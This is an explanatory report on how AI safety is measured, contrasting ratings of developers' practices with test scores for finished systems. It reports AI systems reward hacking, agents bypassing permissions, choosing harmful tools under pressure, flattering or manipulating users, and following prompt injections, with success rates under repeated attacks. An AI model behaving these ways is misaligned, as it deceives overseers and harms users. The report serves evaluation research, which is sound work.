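# Process and outcome metrics for AI safety: can numbers fairly compare technical approaches?

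## What is a process metric, and what is an outcome metric?

AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Much of the evidence about how safe these systems are, and which methods work best to make them safer, comes as numbers called process metrics and outcome metrics. A process metric describes what a developer does or discloses while building and releasing a system, such as whether outsiders tested the model before release or whether the company has published rules for handling dangerous abilities. An outcome metric describes how the finished system behaves, usually under test, such as how often it complies with harmful requests or cheats on a task. The finished system includes the model and the filters, instructions and tools the developer releases with it.

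### Structure, process and outcome in medicine

The terms come from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), by the physician Avedis Donabedian, sorted the existing ways of judging care by whether they look at structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including the buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and how the hospital is run and funded. Process is what the doctors do, such as taking a full history, ordering the right tests and operating competently. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

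Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but he also gave a long list of reasons for caution. Patients recover or die for reasons that have nothing to do with their doctors. Some results take decades to appear. Even an accurate death rate doesn't show where in the hospital the fault lies. It also isn't always obvious what a good result is. Fixing a dislocated hip in one position was considered good medicine, but it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or riding a horse.

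Process measures assess more directly whether doctors practise medicine properly, but they require a justified standard of good practice. They also depend on records. An assessor who marks down a thin clinical file may be judging the record-keeping rather than the care, and Donabedian cited a study of general practice which found that poor records could accompany excellent treatment. Structure is the easiest to observe, but using it to judge care assumes that a good setting leads to good care. In New York City, hospitals earned accreditation mainly by meeting organisational standards, and accreditation alone did not appear to be associated with better care.

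Donabedian thought a chain of events was a more accurate description than a set of separate categories. Each event is the goal of the one before it and a condition for the next, so the link between each adjacent pair needs its own evidence. Researchers often skip the intermediate links and relate, say, staffing directly to survival. He warned that such causal inferences get weaker the further apart the two events are in the chain.

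### Four links in AI

The same chain applies to AI, with four links: the organisation, its development practice, the behaviour of the finished system, and harm in use.

The organisation corresponds to Donabedian's structure. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they publicly report how they govern safety decisions. One company received 25% on that item because its document described the stages of a decision but gave too little detail on which governing bodies take part. Development practice corresponds to process. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes an indicator for whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model before its release.

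One measure of the finished system's behaviour is how often it reward hacks, which means exploiting a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Harm in use is the damage a released system does in the world, and one attempt to measure it is a count of publicly reported serious incidents.

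In this report, process metrics measure the organisation and its development practice, and outcome metrics measure the finished system's behaviour, the third link in the chain. Donabedian used "outcome" to mean the patient's health, whose counterpart in AI is harm in use, the next link. People who assess AI measure behaviour instead for practical reasons. The Future of Life Institute concedes that many real harms are difficult to quantify, attribute or compare across companies, and a test can produce a result before anyone gets hurt.

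An outcome metric is therefore a surrogate, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because they assume the two move together. Doctors use a surrogate when they judge a patient's health by a blood test. With AI, the assumption can fail in either direction. A chatbot may refuse every request for a fraudulent email in a test and still help a fraudster who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. Another may fail the same test badly and do little damage because hardly anybody uses it. Harm depends on who uses a system, for what, and what barriers lie between its output and real-world effects. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) treats the system in use, not just the model, as the thing to govern. It also distinguishes governance activity (policies, committees, dashboards, audit evidence) from the reduction of risk, a caution that applies to process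 metrics.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely measures of AI systems relate to harm. It covers 791 measures from 257 computing papers, each proposed as a way to check an AI system against an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy. Of these, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some measures counting under both; 25.4% assess the interaction between users and outputs. One typical measure is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, which describes the text, not its effect on readers. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. Only about 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The review is a limited guide to AI safety in 2026 because its database search stopped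 at August 2023 and about 90% of its measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, so it has little to offer on the newer tests of chatbots and agents.

In machine learning, the words also distinguish ways of training a model rather than ways of assessing safety. Ought, an AI research organisation, contrasts process-based systems, whose reasoning steps people supervise directly, with outcome-based systems, which learn only from final results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses "process" in another sense. It recommends "process" evidence about the intermediate steps of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because an agent can bypass a permission on its way to a correct answer. Those steps are still behaviour of the finished system, so measures of them count as outcome metrics in the sense defined above.

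### Two invented developers

Suppose a developer called Northgate has a detailed safety framework, a protected channel for employees who want to report a danger, and a contract with an outside laboratory that spends four weeks testing each model before release. An assessor scores its practices 90 out of 100. Someone then sends Northgate's released chatbot 100 requests for help with serious crimes, and it complies with 35.

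The assessor need not have made a mistake, because the score of 90 measures Northgate's effort and openness but not whether the effort had any effect. Northgate may have tested for help with biological weapons but never for help with fraud. It may have found the problem and reported it to managers who released the chatbot anyway. Or it may have done everything anyone knows how to do, with methods that do not yet work well.

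A rival, Southmoor, publishes no framework, has no reporting channel and ignores questionnaires. Its practices earn 20 points, but its chatbot complies with only 3 of the same 100 requests. There are several possible explanations. Southmoor may have built its chatbot on a model that another company had trained for safety and released for anyone to download. It may have trained on the test requests, if they were public. It may do careful work without disclosing it. The chatbot may also refuse anything that mentions a weapon, including a historian's questions about the siege of Vienna.

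Which of the two is safer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer who wants a chatbot this month, for uses that resemble the test, has some reason to prefer Southmoor's. A regulator who worries about what each company will do when its next model turns out to be dangerous can learn very little from a chatbot's failure to refuse 3 requests in 100. Northgate's outside testing and reporting channel matter more to the regulator, though they don't guarantee that the company will respond well.

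Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, is a real case similar to Southmoor. The Future of Life Institute gave it an overall D- and noted that it had published no full safety framework, but in the same document credited it with stronger test results than expected. Alibaba Cloud did not return the institute's survey, so its low grade may partly reflect what it discloses rather than what it does.

### Terms for reading a test score

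A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, contains over 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to elicit help with things such as chemical weapons, terrorism or financial crime, and pairs each with a harmless request.

The construct is the attribute that a score should reflect. For Fortress's risk score, it is roughly how readily a system gives dangerous help to someone seeking it. Fortress also includes harmless requests, because a program that refused everything would get a perfect risk score but be useless. Scale AI therefore publishes a separate score for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A reader who takes the risk score alone as a measure of good judgement has mistaken its construct.

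To avoid reading thousands of answers by hand, testers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. A judge might receive a request for a forged invoice, the model's answer, and a short list of questions, such as whether the answer supplies a usable template, and mark each question yes or no. Fortress uses a panel of judges with a list of questions specific to each prompt. Judges make mistakes, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* advises testers to report, where possible, how well a judge agrees with human labels.

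Spearman rank correlation measures how far two scores put the same things in the same order. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones, and values near 0 indicate no consistent relation. With *n* items and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Say that five systems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a safety test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a test of general ability. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two tests order the systems in much the same way. Only order enters the calculation: whether the last system trails by one point or by fifty makes no difference. A high value also leaves the reason for the agreement open. Donabedian made a related point about simple indices of hospital quality, which researchers justified by showing that they correlated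 with one another; without a demonstrated causal link, he thought, this might be an unsure foundation.

### Developers, finished systems and techniques

A safety ranking can compare developers, finished systems or techniques. Confusion over which of these a number describes causes a good deal of trouble.

The AI Safety Index grades developers, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that its grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in production. The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, compares systems instead. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes how it averages each model's results on six tests into one score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A single developer can have several systems on such a list, and they may differ from one another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the 62.8% rate of reward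 hacking mentioned above. In iAfrica's account of the same tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time. These figures come from different tests as well as different systems, and neither would serve as a grade for Google.

A technique is a technical method for making systems safer, such as safety training, a filter on outputs, or an interpretability tool, which helps researchers see what a model computes internally. To compare two filters, a researcher could attach each in turn to the same model, send the same 200 harmful requests, and count the harmful answers that get through. Since only the filter changes, the difference in the counts is due to the filters, at least for that model and those requests. Comparing two companies' finished systems doesn't isolate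 the effect of the filter, because the systems also differ in their underlying model, training and instructions.

Donabedian observed that a hospital's survival rate reflects both what medical science can achieve and how fully the doctors applied it, and a study may aim to separate the two. Similarly, if a finished AI system gives many harmful answers, its safety training method may be weak, or the developer may have applied a good method carelessly, and the system's score would be the same in either case.

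## What do ratings of developers' practices measure?

Assessors rate AI developers mostly from what the companies publish about their testing and governance and from their written answers to questionnaires. The main example in this section is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024, now about twice a year. The latest edition the institute lists is the fourth, from July 2026.

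### How the institute arrives at a grade

For this edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly for their models' standing on a public leaderboard and their continued investment in new models. They collected evidence until 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a specific question about a company, such as whether it rewards outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. The evidence came from model documentation, research papers, company policies, news reports, published test results and a 35-question survey the institute emailed to the companies in April.

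The staff arranged this material in grading sheets, with a column for each company. One sheet covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists nine biological items, from virology troubleshooting questions to a bounty for outsiders who defeat the model's safeguards. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned".

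Seven outside reviewers, who are AI researchers and governance experts, read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute supplied grading scales with absolute standards, so the reviewers weren't simply ranking the companies against one another, but it set no weights for the indicators within a domain. Each reviewer decided what mattered most. Letters convert to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domains:

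overall score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*₆) / 6,

where each *D* is the mean grade in one domain. The results were as follows.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | yes |
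| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | no |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | no |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | no |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, because the boundary is at 2.3. Ranks can do the same. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 ratings, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another, so a modest gain could move a company up several places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth by gaining 0.22 points. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders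 cannot tell whether a gap of that size exceeds the ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

### What the 37 indicators are about

The institute groups its indicators by topic. The table below uses this report's own grouping, which places each indicator by the link it covers in the chain from organisation to harm. Disclosure has a separate row because many indicators measure whether a company publishes or says something.

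| Link | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4 | risk governance; company structure and mandate; quality of whistleblowing policy; reporting culture and whistleblowing record |
| Development practice | 14 | dangerous-capability tests; human uplift trials (experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm); independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties; protection of safeguards against further training; watermarking; user privacy; military use; risk identification; risk analysis; risk treatment; internal monitoring and control; support for outside research |
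| Disclosure and public statements | 14 | methods for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests; existential safety strategy; published safety research; openness of whistleblowing policy; system prompts (a model's standing instructions); specifications of intended behaviour; G7 reporting; EU code of practice; Seoul safety commitments; answering the institute's survey; endorsing a statement on superintelligence; incident reporting; communication about extreme risks; engagement with safety legislation |
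| System behaviour | 4 | HELM Safety; HELM AIR; TrustLLM; Center for AI Safety benchmarks |
| Harm in use | 1 | major safety incidents and the company's response |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, published research could count as practice, and watermarking as behaviour. But the index would still be overwhelmingly a process metric if a few indicators moved, because only the four benchmark results and the incident record concern what systems do or the consequences.

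All five of those indicators belong to the Current Harms domain, which the Future of Life Institute describes as covering outcomes, although four of the domain's nine indicators concern company conduct, such as military contracts. The domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so the largest possible improvement in it, from 0 to 4.3, would add only 0.72 points. That would raise Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to 1.05, a D. Meta came fourth overall with a D- for Current Harms, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each had a C- in that domain.

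### Two narrower ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which people build other products. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the resources that go into a model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use. Each indicator is worth one point. A company can earn a point by disclosing how much water it used in the final training run, and another by measuring and disclosing how well its safety measures work, even if they work badly.

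The mean score on the transparency index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI ranked second in the AI Safety Index but fifth on transparency among the six companies scored in all three editions of the transparency index. The two rankings are consistent because much of the transparency index covers training data, computing resources and usage, which have little bearing on whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities.

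The mean had been 58 the year before, but the fall is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, says that the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report on themselves also dropped, from 74% to 30%. Four of the 13 companies were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 49, so adding the newcomers lowered the mean by more than eight points. Individual companies that withdrew information they had previously published are better evidence of declining disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an otherwise high scorer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

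SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates the safety frameworks in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and governing that process. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings meant that a framework didn't mention a principle, and 100% meant exemplary implementation. Anthropic received 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had done some good safety research but scored low because its policies lacked firm commitments. SaferAI has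 since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are out of date.

These framework ratings are not independent of the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute took the index's four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. If both organisations rate a framework highly, their agreement is weaker support for it than if the institute had gathered its evidence separately.

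### What companies say and what they do

A "Not Mentioned" entry on a grading sheet may mean that a company ran no test, or that it ran one and didn't publish the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice using public evidence. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

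Transparency scores are ambiguous in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral 0 on the web crawling indicator, which covers disclosure of the name of the program that collects training data and how websites can opt out. The assessors found no information on either, so the score doesn't show whether Mistral has a good opt-out procedure.

Openness can also expose a company to criticism that less open companies avoid. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own internal use of a model. It disclosed that the outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before such use begins.

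Reviewers can sometimes check a policy against conduct when people outside the company have supplied evidence. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging it. They had little evidence of any kind for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, though some pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a healthy culture, since there would also be none if employees were afraid to speak. More generally, reviewers for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had already found a persistent gap between published governance frameworks and what companies did.

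Scores are harder to interpret when companies don't answer the survey. The four companies that didn't respond took the bottom four places. This may be partly because reviewers had less evidence without a reply, and because one of the 37 indicators is about answering the survey. But a company with few safety practices also has less to gain from describing them, and we can't separate the two explanations using the scores. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores were only 0.01 apart. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but reviewers also criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale.

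Wan and colleagues found a related effect in the transparency index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers had to compile, and the researchers concluded that scores depend considerably on a company's effort. But effort doesn't explain everything. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI as having written its own report and Anthropic as not having done so, yet Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, plus others that OpenAI didn't.

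### Reviewers' discretion

Because reviewers can weigh indicators differently, two who read the same evidence correctly can give a company quite different grades. Suppose a company's benchmark results deserve a B (3.0) and its record of real incidents an F (0). A reviewer who puts 80% of the weight on benchmarks and 20% on incidents gives the company 2.4, a C+. A reviewer who reverses those weights gives it 0.6, a fail.

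There are good reasons to let reviewers use discretion, since fixed weights would make them count every lawsuit over a death for the same number of points, whatever the circumstances. In the Summer 2026 edition, reviewers lowered the Current Harms grades of companies with strong benchmark results because of documented or alleged harms to users. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this discretion is in tension with consistency across reviewers and domains.

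Averaging over several reviewers reduces the influence of one person's unusual priorities, but not of a view they all share. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute itself has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. This matters little for indicators anyone can check, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, but much more for Existential Safety, where reviewers judge whether a plan for controlling future systems is credible. No company got above a D+ in that category. One of the disclosure indicators also rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but disagrees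 with that policy would lose credit on that indicator.

### Promises that companies withdraw

A safety framework consists partly of promises about future conduct, so a grade can go out of date when a company revises those promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped the promise by the Summer 2026 edition. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

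The letter grades barely reflect the change. Between the December and July editions, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also judged its framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds and provisions for outside review, which probably explains the rise. Someone relying on Anthropic's promise to pause would have seen a better grade in July and might not have realised that the promise was gone. The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the grade for noticing such a change.

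### Developers of open models

Mistral, which came last, releases open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own, because the businesses that adopt its models decide how to train them further and can add the safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replied in an AFP story carried by NDTV that his organisation had contacted Mistral many times but got no answer to its survey. That explains why some information was missing, but doesn't address whether the framework suits open models.

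On some indicators Mistral has a point. A developer has little control over whether users retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, or over which filters they use. A low mark on such indicators can still reflect a real risk, because the people who remove the safeguards may not be responsible businesses. Other indicators apply to every developer. Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities before release. Such testing is arguably more important for an open model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

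The transparency index provides some evidence that open developers don't inevitably do badly. As a group, the five developers with open flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones in every domain. But Wan and colleagues found that scores varied widely among the five. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mistral was among the lowest scorers overall, but the researchers assessed its Mistral Medium 3 and grouped it with the closed developers, so unfairness to open models can't explain its low score on this index.

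### Chinese developers under different rules

Comparing Chinese and American companies is also difficult because Chinese law requires some of what American companies do by choice. The Future of Life Institute lists binding Chinese rules on registering algorithms, assessing security before deployment and labelling AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. It gave reviewers a summary of the relevant rules for each domain so that they wouldn't assume a company without a voluntary pledge had no safeguards. In December the institute had gone further, saying that these rules gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators.

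How much credit a company should get for obeying the law depends on the purpose of the comparison, as it did with Northgate and Southmoor. An assessor who wants to predict what a company would do voluntarily has reason to discount safeguards that the law requires. The institute leans this way in its recommendations, attributing the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to regulation rather than leadership on safety. It gives DeepSeek the same explanation and the same three recommendations, word for word, which suggests it had little evidence specific to each company.

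Regulation can't explain all the low grades. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the extreme risks of the most advanced models, and a Shenzhen rule that requires risk assessment doesn't cover Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. So an F for Risk Assessment can't mean that graders overlooked dangerous-capability testing that national law already required. It may still mean that a company didn't disclose testing it had done.

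### Why laws mostly require practices

Lawmakers also have to choose between regulating practices and regulating results. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished rules that require firms to plan for and manage risks from performance-based rules, which require a result and let the firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule might require a food factory to identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter, while a performance-based rule would limit the bacteria in the finished product. Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based rules make most sense when firms differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring the result.

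Both conditions hold in AI, and the legal provisions that the Future of Life Institute put before its reviewers are mainly management-based. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, commit to evaluating their models with methods at least as good as the state of the art. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits. None of these duties sets a pass mark, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that a model may comply with, so a developer could meet California's reporting duty by publishing an alarming result.

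Such laws will also change which differences between developers the ratings can show. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Once the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, assessors can't infer a company's priorities from whether it has one. They have to judge the framework's contents and whether the company follows it.

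American policy may be moving towards regulating AI by results. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This requirement still concerns practice. They also describe three bills in Congress that would create a regulator to oversee evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. To use that power, officials would have to decide which test results show that a model is too dangerous to release.

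## How are safety scores for finished systems produced?

To score a finished system, a tester chooses which hazards to cover, writes or collects test items, sets the system's configuration, runs the items, judges the answers and combines the judgements into a number. The choices made at each step can change the result. Two measures launched on 1 December 2026 differ at nearly every step. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which gives each model one score for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports separate results on 17 benchmarks, many of which test what AI agents do rather than what they refuse.

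### Choosing the hazards

The Safety Index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. These include help with cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement. It also left out data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It plans to add such areas later. The narrow scope makes answers easier to score, but a chatbot that constantly flatters its users could still rank first.

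Gray Swan sorts its benchmarks into nine risk areas, four catastrophic (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). Its figures therefore cover behaviour that the Safety Index leaves out. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering users).

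Not every model has a result for every test, however. In early December the tracker listed 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An average of all the available results for each model would therefore cover different hazards for different models.

Developers who report their own safety results can choose which benchmarks to use. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It found that the developers who did report safety results mostly used a narrow and idiosyncratic selection. To address this, it ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

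### Writing and collecting the items

Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with one of its own. The public ones are FORTRESS-AA, its version of Scale AI's benchmark of dangerous requests; CyberSecEval-AA, which covers cybersecurity; OR-Bench-AA, which covers over-refusal; and Iris Safety-AA. Its own evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether a model still refuses when the requester uses common methods of getting around refusals.

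Outsiders can check public test items for mistakes, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its items private to prevent this, so readers have to trust its description of what it asks.

Small changes to a test item can have large effects. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, which gives an agent a task and two tools, a safe one that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name, OpenAI's o4-mini chose it 59.3% of the time, up from 15.8%, and Claude 4 Sonnet went from 12.2% to 47.1%, even though the models were told that the tool's consequences were the same. Pressure also raised the average rate of harmful choices from 18.6% to 46.9%. These models are now old, but any test author still has to decide how plainly to label the harmful choice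 and how hard to push the agent towards it.

Another problem is that an attack developed against one model may work unusually well on that model. Scale Labs tried to avoid this in an adversarial dataset by having writers compose 91.5% of the prompts without a particular model in mind. The person who selected the prompts had not seen any model's answers. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions to break anonymous models. It has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Paid competitors probably find stronger attacks than writers working without a target, but their attacks may work better against the models they practised on than against later models.

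### Setting the configuration

A model's safety score can vary widely with the filters, instructions and settings used with it. Artificial Analysis tries to reproduce what a motivated wrongdoer would encounter. It tests proprietary models through their developers' online services, so any filters there can affect the result. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, since a wrongdoer who downloads a model can leave them out.

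This is a sensible way to estimate what is available to a wrongdoer, but it doesn't compare how well developers trained their models. It is also of little use to a bank assessing an open-weight model that it intends to run behind its own filter. The cloud company Ubicloud, by contrast, leaves out of its safety score any prompt that a provider's filter blocks before it reaches the model, and reports those prompts separately. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. Counting the blocked requests as refusals gives a refusal rate of 90%, while Ubicloud's method gives 75%.

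In Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent, 3.70% of prompt-injection attacks succeeded against the model alone. With additional safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, which would show readers how much protection would be lost if the safeguards failed.

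Ordinary settings also affect safety scores. When Cisco tested 15 commercial models in a study published in May 2026, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning the mode on cut the rate to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the mode was off by default. Readers of a leaderboard that listed only "Grok 4.1 Fast" couldn't tell which setting had been tested.

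### Deciding how many attempts to allow

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to give a simulated attacker. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong prompt injection got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. For the same model and kind of attack, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

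If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rate at 100 is far lower, so the attempts can't all have been independent with the same chance of success. Presumably some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. Testers therefore have to measure the 100-attempt rate, because they can't calculate it from the one-attempt rate.

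The number of attempts an attacker gets also varies within the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure the chance that safeguards break within one attempt, while the prompt-injection rates that iAfrica reports are for 15 attempts. The attacker therefore had many more chances in the test behind Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection than in the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra's similar 1.4% on chemical misuse.

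Cisco's study suggests that changing the attacker's persistence can change the ranking as well as the level. The company compared attacks consisting of one message with attacks that developed over a conversation. SC Media gives both success rates for these models, where lower is safer:

| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
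| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the Spearman correlation for these five is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Amazon's model ranks last on single messages and third in conversation. Another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest conversational rate of all 15 models, about 8%, despite a relatively high single-message rate. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models need outside protection, but that wouldn't explain why the order changed.

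### Judging the answers

To compute the Safety Index, a person or a program has to decide whether each answer is a refusal. Most answers are easy to classify. The difficult ones include answers whose tone doesn't match their content, such as a stern warning followed by the dangerous instructions, or cheerful agreement followed by nothing useful.

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge model can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, which is about 29. The reported failure rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%, and most of the flagged answers are fine. If the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, it may still rank the models correctly, but it may not if one model's writing style triggers more false flags.

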